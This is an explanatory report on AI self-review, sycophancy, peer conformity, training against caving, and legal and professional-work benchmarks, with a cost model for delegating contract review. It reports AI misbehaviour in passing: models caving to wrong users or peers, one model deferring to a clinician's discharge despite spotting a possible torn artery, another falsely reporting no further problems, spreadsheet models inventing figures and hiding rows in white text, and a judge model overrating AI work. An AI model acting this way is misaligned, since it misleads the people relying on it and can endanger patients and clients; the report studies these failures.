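Self-review has a poor reputation, largely because of a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), that study found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when nobody told them whether their first answer was right. Some earlier successes had relied on the answer key to decide when the model should revise.

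Stav and colleagues repeated the exercise with five newer models and found that the result depends on the task. In SAT problems, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and a solution is hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some much harder to check than others. The table gives accuracy before and after self-review.

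| Model | SAT, before (%) | SAT, after (%) | BBEH multiple choice, before (%) | BBEH multiple choice, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

Self-review barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the BBEH questions, because it turned 12.75% of all the model's answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On SAT, it turned no right answers wrong. Across the BBEH tasks, the gain from self-review was larger where two other models had judged the answers easier to verify.

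Contract work includes both kinds of task. A model can recheck whether clause 7 cites clause 10.1 by rereading the text, but rereading may only produce another opinion on whether "reasonable endeavours" covers a particular expense.

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two methods that do this with reinforcement learning, SCoRe and S²R. In SCoRe, as Nam and colleagues describe it, the model answers twice and earns a reward for improving on its first answer. The training keeps that first answer close to what the original model would have written. Otherwise, the model could presumably earn the reward by making its first answer worse.

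Nam and colleagues trained small open models on conversations containing planted mistakes, rewarding them for right answers. In tests with mistakes in the conversation, these models did 43% to 60% better than models given the same training without planted mistakes. This is a large effect on errors that persist because they are already in the conversation. The method needs questions with verifiable answers, and the tests did not include users insisting that a right answer was wrong.

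### A second model as reviewer

A user can ask a second model instead of asking the same one again. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about contracts, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the second model will also miss about 10 of the 100 questions the first model missed. If they mostly fail on the same questions, it might miss 70 of them.

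| Outcome | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 870 |
| Only the first model wrong | 90 | 30 |
| Only the second model wrong | 90 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 70 |

A lawyer who looks into every disagreement finds 90 of the first model's 100 errors if the two models' errors are unrelated, but only 30 if they overlap. Overlap also makes the answers on which the models agree less trustworthy. With unrelated errors, 10 of 820 agreed answers (1.2%) are wrong, compared with 70 of 940 (7.4%) with overlapping errors, which is not much better than one model's 10% error rate. The overlap in the second column is plausible, since it was 78% on made-up vocabulary in Wu and Xiao's tests.

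Dechtiar and colleagues warn that a reviewer from the same model family tends to share the blind spots of the model it reviews. When a definition is missing, though, whether the reviewer has clause 1 probably matters more than who built the reviewer.

If the reviewer's verdict goes back to the first model, that model may accept it even if it is wrong. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models what other models had supposedly answered. When one peer gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 11% of their right answers on MMLU, the exam questions that Lee also used. When four peers gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 23% on MMLU and 71% on short factual questions. It is safer to have the reviewer answer without seeing the first answer and to send any disagreement to a person.

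Hussain and Nielbo also tried to fix the problem with instructions. In one of their own prompts, they told the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name, much as a careful user would. With that prompt, models kept 4.9 points more of their right answers but accepted 10.7 points fewer corrections. With Reflection, the strongest earlier method, they kept 7.9 points more right answers and accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. At those rates, an instruction like Reflection helps overall only if more than about two-thirds of the disputed answers were right to begin with. That share may well be lower when a lawyer objects selectively.

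Working through the question before answering was the one exception. On MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it improved the models' resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and their acceptance of right ones by 9.6. It made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that a confident peer looks the same to the model whether right or wrong, so an instruction can only make the model more or less likely to accept what a peer says, while a derivation gives it something to check the claim against. They expect that looking up a source or running a tool would work more widely, but haven't tested it.

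### Checks that follow a rule

A short program can check whether a quoted sentence appears in the contract, whether clause 10.1 exists, or whether a column adds up, without relying on a language model's judgement. It gives the same result however firmly the user objects.

Such programs could take over much of contract checking. In ContractScrub, two-thirds of the errors (1,006 of 1,509) are either capitalised terms without a definition or defined terms without their capitals, and a program could at least list the candidates for both. Someone would still have to discard false alarms, such as company names and words used in their ordinary sense. A program also can't detect that a reference to clause 9.1 should point to 10.1 if both clauses exist. Rules can also go wrong when information is missing. In Panda's tests, models applied accounting relationships to incomplete accounts and flagged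 accounts that were correct.

Dechtiar and colleagues combine rules with models. Instead of asking whether an answer is right, which is hard, their system asks four narrower questions:

- Are the citations valid?
- Do the cited passages concern the topic of the question?
- Do the passages cover every defined term they mention?
- Do they support the answer?

A language model then chooses among the possible answers, and an acceptance rule decides whether the new one replaces the old.

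The first version of the system changed right answers to wrong ones at a rate of 5.3% on the development contracts. After the researchers traced its decisions and revised it, the rate fell to 0.9%, and on the separate set it fell from 4.4% to 1.2%. But the system also failed to make about three-quarters of the repairs it could have made. Strict acceptance rules can produce a tool that rarely makes things worse but often leaves mistakes in place. Erring in that direction seems right when a lawyer will read the result anyway, but it means that an unchanged answer isn't evidence that the answer was right.

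### Training a model to hold firm

Developers have tried to train sycophancy away since at least 2023. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that Google's PaLM models stopped following users' wrong opinions about simple sums after extra training on artificial examples. The training worked best when the researchers left out examples whose answers the model didn't know.

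A model can pass a test like that by ignoring users, so *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measured how often models corrected an answer when given evidence, as well as how often they caved when a user suggested a wrong answer (the cave rate). The researchers trained each model on pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better. In one version, the better reply kept a right answer under pressure. A combined version added pairs in which the better reply accepted evidence. The table gives the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

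| Questions | Cave rate, hold-firm training | Corrections from evidence, hold-firm training | Cave rate, combined training | Corrections from evidence, combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims against sources | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical word problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

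The third row is the most worrying for document work, because checking a claim against a passage is close to what a contract reviewer does. Before it was trained to hold firm, this model corrected about 80% of its errors on such questions when shown the evidence. The training cut that rate by more than half.

The same training doesn't always do this damage. On obscure facts, it made the model both firmer and more open to evidence. The combined training improved both firmness and openness to evidence on three of the four sets of questions, but on only two sets for Llama 3.2 3B and one for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 rarely gave in before any training, and the hold-firm version made it give in more often on all four sets.

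Instructions and steering meant to stop a model from caving can also make it less open to correction. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts against sycophancy reduced both sycophancy and leading models' willingness to follow a credible source, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. Lee's steering also reduced both caving and correction.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) looked for the same side effect by having a user take both sides of each topic. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just agreeing with the user, while one that agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat is probably stating a fact. When Buchan steered Llama 3 8B away from agreement, agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides and by 14% on well-established facts. A test with only false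 claims about facts would have missed the second drop, because the model hardly ever agreed with those claims before steering.

This result is better than that of the hold-firm training on claims and sources, since most of the lost agreement was worthless. But the steered model was also less willing to confirm that the Earth is round. Buchan tested one small model and a simple form of steering and doesn't argue that more refined methods would fail in the same way.

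### Separating pressure from evidence

The natural response to these findings is to train or test for both goals at once. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the training reward into two parts: one for giving the same answer regardless of pressure, and one for changing the answer when the evidence changes.

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) separates a model's response to pressure from its response to evidence, without retraining. The prompt for each puzzle states how reliable each source is, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much a rational reader should change their belief. Their method runs the model twice, once on the real prompt and once on a copy with the pressure removed and the evidence kept. It then copies the part of the model's internal activity that determines the answer from the second run into the first. With this method, the model resisted pressure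 and accepted evidence every time on these puzzles. Training the model only to resist pressure cut its acceptance of evidence to 1%.

One objection is that anyone who can write the clean prompt could just use the model's answer to it. Yang and Yeung present the double run as an upper limit on what such a method can achieve. A version that needs only the original prompt resisted pressure 73% of the time and accepted evidence 97% of the time. The objection also points to something users can do without access to the model's internals, which is to remove the pressure and keep the evidence by starting a new chat with a carefully written question.

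Claude Sonnet 4.6 also shows that a model can be firm about right answers and still open to correcting wrong ones. On the counter problems, pressure made it drop wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 to 65 percentage points. It told them apart by recalculating, which is possible only when the conversation contains the information needed.

### The Termination Date conversation again

The manager's objection was "I don't think that's right." A better second message would go in a new chat with the agreement attached:

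"Clause 1 defines 'Termination Date' as the last day of the notice period. The retailer gave notice on 1 March. Under clauses 1, 12 and 18, on what date must the consultancy return the papers? Quote the words you rely on and show how you count the days."

This leaves out the manager's opinion and the model's earlier answer, and includes the definition that was missing from both replies. Some steps are better supported by evidence than others, and none of these studies tested the full sequence.

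| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supply clause 1 | Tested on contracts | Wu and Xiao's questions, many of which turned on a definition |
| Start a new chat | Tested on other tasks | Nam and colleagues found that earlier wrong answers lower accuracy |
| Ask without giving a view | Tested on matters of opinion | Dubois and colleagues; Parikh |
| Ask for the working | Tested on exam questions | Hussain and Nielbo, for answers the model can derive |
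| Ask for the exact words | Plausible | A search can verify a quotation |
| Check the quotation and the date with software | Plausible here | Dechtiar and colleagues tested citation checks as part of a larger system |
| Give another company's model the same clauses, without the first answer | Plausible | Depends on how far the two models' errors overlap |

A manager who doesn't know about clause 1 can't quote it. But the capital letters in "Termination Date" suggest that the agreement defines the term, so a program can search for the place where it appears in quotation marks and add that clause to the prompt. With clauses 1 and 12 in the prompt, the model has the information it needs to count 30 days from 1 March and reach 31 March. The manager can check that count on a calendar.

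## How close do models come to finished professional work?

The best models meet about 96% of the requirements in a set of realistic legal assignments, but they fully complete only about a quarter of the assignments. They do much better in tests that give partial credit, and have matched or outscored lawyers in some of them. The strict tests have no scores for professionals, so a low completion rate doesn't show that professionals would do better.

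### A partner's request

Much of the evidence on finished legal work comes from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 grading criteria. The instructions read like a partner's request to a junior lawyer. They average fifty words and don't identify the relevant files.

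One task concerns the fictional takeover of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The model gets eight important contracts and other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan. It has to find the change-of-control clauses, which can give the other party new rights when a company is sold, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the files. The rubric splits them into 57 criteria, four to nine per issue, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. One criterion requires the memo to mention that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control.

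A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report covering eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. This is a good argument for requiring all nine planted issues. It is weaker for the formatting criteria, because a formatting error counts as much as a missed risk even though a senior lawyer can fix a heading in a minute.

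### From 96% to 27%

Harvey keeps a separate set of tasks private, so that developers can't train their models on them. The table shows results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) on 120 of these tasks, as of 19 November. The last column, which isn't from Vals AI, gives the share of tasks each model would complete if every task had 60 criteria and errors were independent.

| Model | Criteria met (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks completed if errors were independent (%) |
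|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3 | 27.1 | 10 |
| Muse Ember | 95.5 | 25.0 | 6 |
| Wonder | 96.0 | 23.8 | 9 |
| Wonder Full | 96.1 | 23.3 | 9 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7 | 21.3 | 7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6 | 16.3 | 4 |

For Gemini 4 Argon, the calculation is

$$0.963^{60} \approx 0.10$$

A model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion would meet 60 in a row only about 10% of the time. Gemini completed 27% of the tasks, so its errors must cluster in some tasks, which leaves more tasks with none.

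The average of 60 criteria per task comes from the public tasks, and the private ones may differ. Variation in the number of criteria also matters. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, independent errors would leave about 18% of them perfect. For independent errors to leave 27% perfect, every task would need to have only about 35 criteria.

A second result strengthens the case that errors cluster in some tasks. Harvey and Applied Compute gave the model GLM-5.1 extra training on legal work. According to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the trained model met 91.3% of the criteria and completed 12.6% of the tasks. With 60 criteria per task, it would have completed only 0.4% of them if its errors were independent.

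Errors would cluster because the rubric can assign several criteria to one issue. If a memo on the Crestview deal overlooks an issue with six criteria, it will usually fail all six, because it can't give the severity or financial exposure of something it never mentions. It could still meet the other 51 criteria, or 89% of the total, and look nearly complete to someone without the rubric.

If the tasks average 60 criteria, Gemini missed about two per task. Since 27% of its work missed none, the rest missed about three on average. A lawyer could probably fix three faults quickly, but would first have to find them without a list, which is the same problem as checking a document.

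Vals AI's ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 120 tasks. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so Gemini's two-point lead over Muse Ember could be due to chance.

There is less doubt that models are improving. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best score on LAB in May 2026 was 7.1%, from Claude Opus 4.7. Later scores come from revised versions of the test, so comparing them directly with that score is unsafe. But OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* compares two of the company's models under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, completed 4.6% of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, completed 14.6%.

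In the May results, models that checked a draft and then revised it completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, while those that skipped the review completed 1.2 points fewer. These differences are large given that the best score is 7.1%. But they may partly reflect which models did the checking, because Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score and also most visibly corrected its own work.

### When an invented fact cancels the credit

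A memo can meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain something false, because a rubric mostly lists what the work should include. Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly influence which work lawyers prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore also checks each piece of work against the source documents. A single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero.

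| Model | Tasks completed, with hallucination check (%) | Criteria met (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8 | 94.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0 | 93.8 | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1 | 95.5 | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4 | 91.2 | 0.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9 | 96.0 | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2 | 91.0 | 0.75 |

Astra for Law is GPT-6.2 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal research. It met fewer criteria than Muse Spark 1.3 but completed more than twice as many tasks. It produced about four material hallucinations across all 120 tasks (0.03 per task), compared with about 200 for Muse Spark. If Muse Spark's hallucinations were spread at random, only about 19% of its tasks would contain none, so it couldn't have scored much above 19% even if it had met every criterion.

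OpenAI adds that none of Astra for Law's hallucinations occurred in work that met every criterion. So the hallucination check did not lower its score, and every piece of work that failed had missed a requirement. This is encouraging for a reviewer, who can trust more of what is on the page and concentrate on what might be missing. But the tests on omissions showed that missing material is hard to find.

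### Why the two tables don't match

A reader can't combine the two tables into one ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same in both (16.3% and 15.0%), but Qwen 4 Max fell from 21.3% to 9.4%. The hallucination check is one likely reason, but it can't be the only one, because Qwen also met fewer criteria in the second test (91.2%, down from 95.7%).

The two organisations also ran the models differently. Vals AI uses Harvey's own tools and instructions, with some fixes. Artificial Analysis built its own version and said at the July launch that it had replaced Harvey's document tools with a simple way to run code. A model that depends on good tools for editing Word files could do well in one test and badly in the other.

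The graders differ as well, and all of them are language models. Vals AI averages the verdicts of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis found little sign that these models grade their own work more favourably. But even rare grading mistakes can change the results when one failed criterion fails the whole task. If a judge wrongly rejected one criterion in 200, a flawless report graded on 60 criteria would fail about 26% of the time.

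Mistakes in the rubric do the same kind of damage. Before the latest Vals AI run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks had been impossible to complete.

Harvey also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI to law firms and trains its own legal model. A benchmark that general-purpose models usually fail is good advertising for specialised software, and Harvey can train its model for the kind of work that scores well on its own benchmark. However, Harvey has published more than 1,200 of the tasks with their rubrics, so lawyers can judge whether the criteria are fair. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also run their tests independently of Harvey.

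### Requests that leave out the problem

In law, the model is at least instructed to look for change-of-control clauses. *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, often gives less specific instructions. In one of its tasks, a colleague asks whether there is any reason not to send out the first reports on a new client's investment fund that day. The files include a share price for Nerovexa, quoted in South African cents. Someone entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million.

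GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, which together understated the fund by $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It then wrote that it had found no other reason to delay them. A colleague who trusted that would have fixed the small errors and sent the client a report with a $25.7 million mistake.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 50 healthcare and 80 finance tasks. A professional would need an estimated average of 13.6 hours to do a healthcare task and 16.6 hours to do a finance task. The typical task has about 50 or 60 criteria, some of which prohibit a specific error. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results of 30 model configurations, but its results depend heavily on the standard for passing.

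| Standard for passing | Healthcare (%) | Finance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| At most one criterion missed | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4 | 58.3 |

The 90% standard is probably closer to how an office uses a junior colleague's draft, since a manager expects to correct a few things. But the criteria all count equally, so a memo can pass even if its main advice is wrong. In the fund task, a memo could find the $25.7 million error and still recommend releasing the reports before anyone had corrected it. That memo might miss only one criterion in 20 and pass with a score of 95%.

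Few other models came close to Opus 5.5. The median configuration completed 0.6% of its healthcare attempts and 2.5% in finance.

Some failures look like deference to the person asking. In one healthcare task, a clinician asks for a reading of the blood tests before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. The chart also records neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noted a possible vascular cause in its reasoning, but decided not to question the diagnosis unless necessary and supported the discharge. A Grok model given the same chart linked the symptoms to a possible torn artery and recommended emergency evaluation.

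### Questions about a single spreadsheet

Completing a task remains difficult even when all the evidence is in one file. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), also from Surge AI, tests models on 70 questions that professionals wrote about workbooks and data files from 13 fields. The model only has to answer in text. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of its attempts, the best result among the 20 configurations on the September leaderboard, and the median was 19.3%. Each question has about 11 criteria, far fewer than in LAB, but many require a complete list with nothing extra on it.

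One question is which codes in a medical data dictionary identify patients who can't leave home. Eight codes do, and GPT-6 Astra gave three of them, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 38%. The other five were in the same dictionary, but a user could not have told from the answer that they were missing.

In another case, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products as ready and said the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. This information was in another tab, which also showed that only one product was cleared. This is the same kind of error as answering "no related clause" when the contract has one.

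Models would probably score higher on ordinary spreadsheet questions, because the people who wrote these tasks started from work in which leading models had already failed them. The tasks are useful for measuring progress, but Gemini's 38.3% isn't an estimate of how often it would be right about a workbook chosen at random.

### What experts scored on the same work

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models build financial models, which are spreadsheets that forecast a company's accounts or value a takeover. Unusually, experts also built ten of these spreadsheets, and finance professionals graded them alongside two AI models' versions. The graders gave partial credit and deducted more points for mistakes that would take longer to fix.

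| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 |
| Highest score on any task (%) | 88.6 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| Spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to fix (of 10) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average time (hours) | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

The experts scored higher on average, but not by much against GPT-5.4, which outscored them on three of the ten tasks. Both AI models, now several generations old, were about 20 times as fast as the experts, so a modest loss of quality might be acceptable if the errors were easy to find.

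The AI models sometimes typed fixed numbers where formulas belonged, so the spreadsheet looked finished but didn't update when someone changed an assumption. Some balance sheets balanced only because a model had invented a figure. In one spreadsheet, a model had put about 88 unlabelled rows in hidden white text to imitate a standard Excel feature. The experts' usual weakness was a simplistic forecast, such as a constant growth rate, which a reviewer can at least see and question.

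None of the experts earned full marks on any task, so under an all-or-nothing rule like LAB's, they would have scored zero, the same as both AI models. Lawyers wouldn't necessarily score zero on LAB itself, where the criteria are simple yes-or-no statements, but we can't assume they would score 100%. A lawyer who met each criterion 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 5% of tasks with 60 criteria.

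In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick and colleagues also found that the model judge consistently overrated AI work. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% across all 25 tasks in the benchmark, while the human graders gave it 70.9% on the ten they graded. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the sets of tasks differ. If the judges in LAB overrate work to a similar degree, the real completion rates are lower than those in the tables. The bias may be smaller in LAB, since it is easier to check whether a memo mentions a licence than to rate the logic of a spreadsheet.

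### The missing human scores

None of the strict benchmarks (LAB, DAYJOB and GDP.xlsx) includes a score for human professionals, most likely because getting one would take so much expert time. By DAYJOB's own estimates, one human attempt at each of its tasks would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, before any grading. Krumdick and colleagues needed more than 180 hours of expert work to complete ten tasks and more than 50 to grade the results.

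A fair comparison between models and professionals would also be hard to design. Under the DAYJOB instructions, the model must do its best without asking for clarification. A professional would normally ring the person who sent the request, and might do badly if they couldn't. A good lawyer could also lose marks under the rubric for leaving out something the partner already knows.

A strict benchmark without a human score can still show which model is better and whether models are improving. A buyer who trusts the rubric can also use the scores to judge how much of the work will need correction. But the benchmark can't show whether a model is better or worse than the person who does the work now.

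### Legal research and drafting against lawyers

The studies that do include people usually have shorter tasks and give partial credit, and AI has done well in them.

The legal-research edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. Accuracy counted for half of each score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. The products also scored higher than the lawyers on each of the three measures.

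This is good evidence because the lawyers had experience in legal research, had two weeks to do the work, and could use any tool except generative AI. ChatGPT, the only general-purpose product in the study, was about as accurate as the three specialised products, though its sources were weaker.

Lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer depended on context or judgement, and they received fewer scores of zero. Vals AI suggests that they lost marks by writing short, direct answers that left out some points in the reference answer, which a client might not have minded. AI companies could also withdraw before publication, and some did withdraw from an earlier version, so the four that remained may be better than average.

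According to Vals AI, the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions by an average of 31 percentage points, and lost by an average of 9 points where the lawyers were ahead. Those figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the actual gap was between 5 and 9 points, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

Newer products appear stronger. OpenAI reports that in November 2026, Astra for Law earned 90.9% of the available points on a later Vals AI test of legal research. It earned full credit on 112 of 208 questions, or 53.8%, up from about 46% in September. The gap between partial and full credit is much smaller than in LAB, presumably because a research answer has fewer parts than a memo. The lawyers' 69% isn't a baseline for this score because the 2025 study used different questions.

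AI tools were about as reliable as in-house lawyers at drafting contracts in a September 2025 study by LegalBenchmarks.ai, as summarised by LawSites. Thirteen AI tools and a group of lawyers with an average of ten years' experience carried out 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, compared with 57% for the average AI tool. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, at 73.3%, which is one more reliable draft out of 30 than the best lawyer, at 70%.

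The lawyers and the AI tools made different mistakes. In high-risk tasks, such as one with a penalty clause that a New York court might not enforce, specialised legal tools included warnings in 83% of their drafts and general tools in 55%, while the lawyers included none. One lawyer also wrote 9% where the instructions required a 10% penalty, which every AI tool got right. But only a lawyer copied a company's full details from a screenshot, and lawyers were better at avoiding unnecessary concessions to the other side.

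The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the AI tools took seconds. The tasks were mostly short drafting at a junior or middle level, so the study doesn't contradict LAB, where the model has to search a whole client file before writing.

### Comparisons across other professions

OpenAI's GDPval is much broader, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. As Finley and colleagues describe it, an expert compares a professional's work with a model's and chooses the better one without knowing which is which. The model's win rate is how often experts prefer its work. Even when that rate is high, both pieces in a comparison could be unusable, or the winner could contain an error that neither the model nor the expert noticed.

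This method has a clear advantage over a rubric because the expert can reward qualities nobody thought to list and ignore trivial faults. It also includes a human standard from the start, so nobody has to guess how a professional would have scored.

GDPval's tasks give the model more help than DAYJOB's do. In the public part of GDPval, the average request is 337 words long, and three-quarters of the tasks have at most one reference file. DAYJOB requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, and they come with about 20 or more files. OpenAI found that GPT-5 did worse when the request left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. So GDPval mainly measures how well a model does a job that someone has already defined.

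OpenAI has since moved to a longer internal version, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor's. The gain is further evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a human expert.

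## Can models replace the professionals who do this work?

Models can probably already take over much of the work on routine documents. On a large contract, they can save time, but a professional still has to check nearly everything, because one missed error can cost more than the whole review. Economy-wide figures show little job loss so far, though advertisements for some professional jobs have fallen sharply.

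### What people expect

The boldest forecasts come from people who run AI companies. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks". He expected AI to fully automate most computer work within 12 to 18 months and named law and accounting among the vulnerable fields (Angelo, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, 2026). In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields including law and finance, and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

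Both men have since changed their emphasis. By June, Suleyman expected AI to automate mundane tasks but not to take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, according to *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026). *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) called him the latest AI leader to walk back such comments. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had reported a similar shift by Amodei in May. Amodei still expects AI to replace workers eventually. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of his argument, *Anthropic CEO：AI会让你效率翻倍，但总会取代你的工作*, AI first makes junior staff far more productive, then takes over their jobs as automation nears 100%. Suleyman's original 18-month forecast runs until August 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong.

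Other people expect professionals to keep this work, though they expect it to change. In *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (Financial Times; also published in The Irish Times as *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?*, 2026), Sarah O'Connor points out that lawyers attend hearings and project managers visit sites. She cites a study of Norwegian workers who spent 12% of their hours in meetings, where they persuade one another and share knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Faster AI output could mean more meetings, since somebody has to decide what to do with it.

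Meetings alone won't protect many jobs, because a firm would need far fewer people if a model could do the other 88% of the work. Responsibility is a better reason to expect firms to keep professionals. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a change in which a worker hands the task to AI, decides how carefully to check the result, and is still responsible for it.

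A stricter view is that no average score is high enough to justify unsupervised use. *Closing the Loop* (2026) accepts that legal AI is useful but argues that legal work requires provable guarantees as well as high accuracy. It proposes having a language model write drafts and a deterministic program verify them, so that output that fails the check never reaches the user. This would work for rule-based checks, but it is hard to see how a program could prove what a vague clause means, and human lawyers don't offer such proofs either.

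### When delegation pays

Much of this disagreement comes down to how many errors survive and what they cost. Giving a document to a model pays when

$$C + e_m L \;<\; H + e_h L$$

Here C is the time the professional spends working with the model, including writing the request, checking the output and making any corrections, and H is the time to do the work by hand. L is the number of hours lost to one serious error that nobody catches. The expected number of such errors is e_m with the model and e_h without it.

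Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a similar comparison to calculate a break-even time per error, which is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each extra error wastes less than 600 minutes on average.

The table applies the rule to a routine confidentiality agreement and a large acquisition contract. All the figures are invented.

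| Way of working | Professional's time (hours) | Surviving errors per contract | Cost of one error (hours) | Total cost (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement, by hand | 1 | 0.02 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Same, model with a 15-minute check | 0.25 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Same, model with no check | 0.05 | 0.06 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Acquisition contract, by hand | 60 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 110 |
| Same, model with every clause checked | 40 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 90 |
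| Same, model with a fifth of clauses checked | 8 | 0.41 | 1,000 | 418 |

The model is easily the better choice for the confidentiality agreement. Even if nobody checks its output, using it is better than spending an hour on careful work, as long as the harm from a surviving error is equivalent to less than about 24 hours of work. That condition probably wouldn't hold for an agreement that protects a company's main trade secret.

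The acquisition contract has 200 clauses, and each takes 12 minutes to check. The model makes an average of one serious error for every two contracts, and a lawyer who checks the affected clause catches the error 90% of the time. Using the model is worthwhile if the lawyer checks every clause, but checking takes two-thirds as long as doing the work by hand. If the lawyer checks only a fifth of the clauses, using the model is far worse than not using it.

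The lawyer has to read everything because the model is equally confident throughout, so its confidence doesn't show where the mistakes are. Suppose it marked 40 clauses as doubtful, and those 40 contained all its serious errors. Checking them would take 8 hours and leave 0.05 errors, bringing the total to 58 hours instead of 90, so uninformative confidence adds 32 hours per contract. If the marks were no better than chance, relying on them would bring the total back to 418 hours. That could easily happen with an unusual contract, since DeepSeek's stated confidence didn't predict its errors on redefined words. Marking clauses also wouldn't help with a missing clause, which isn't among the 200.

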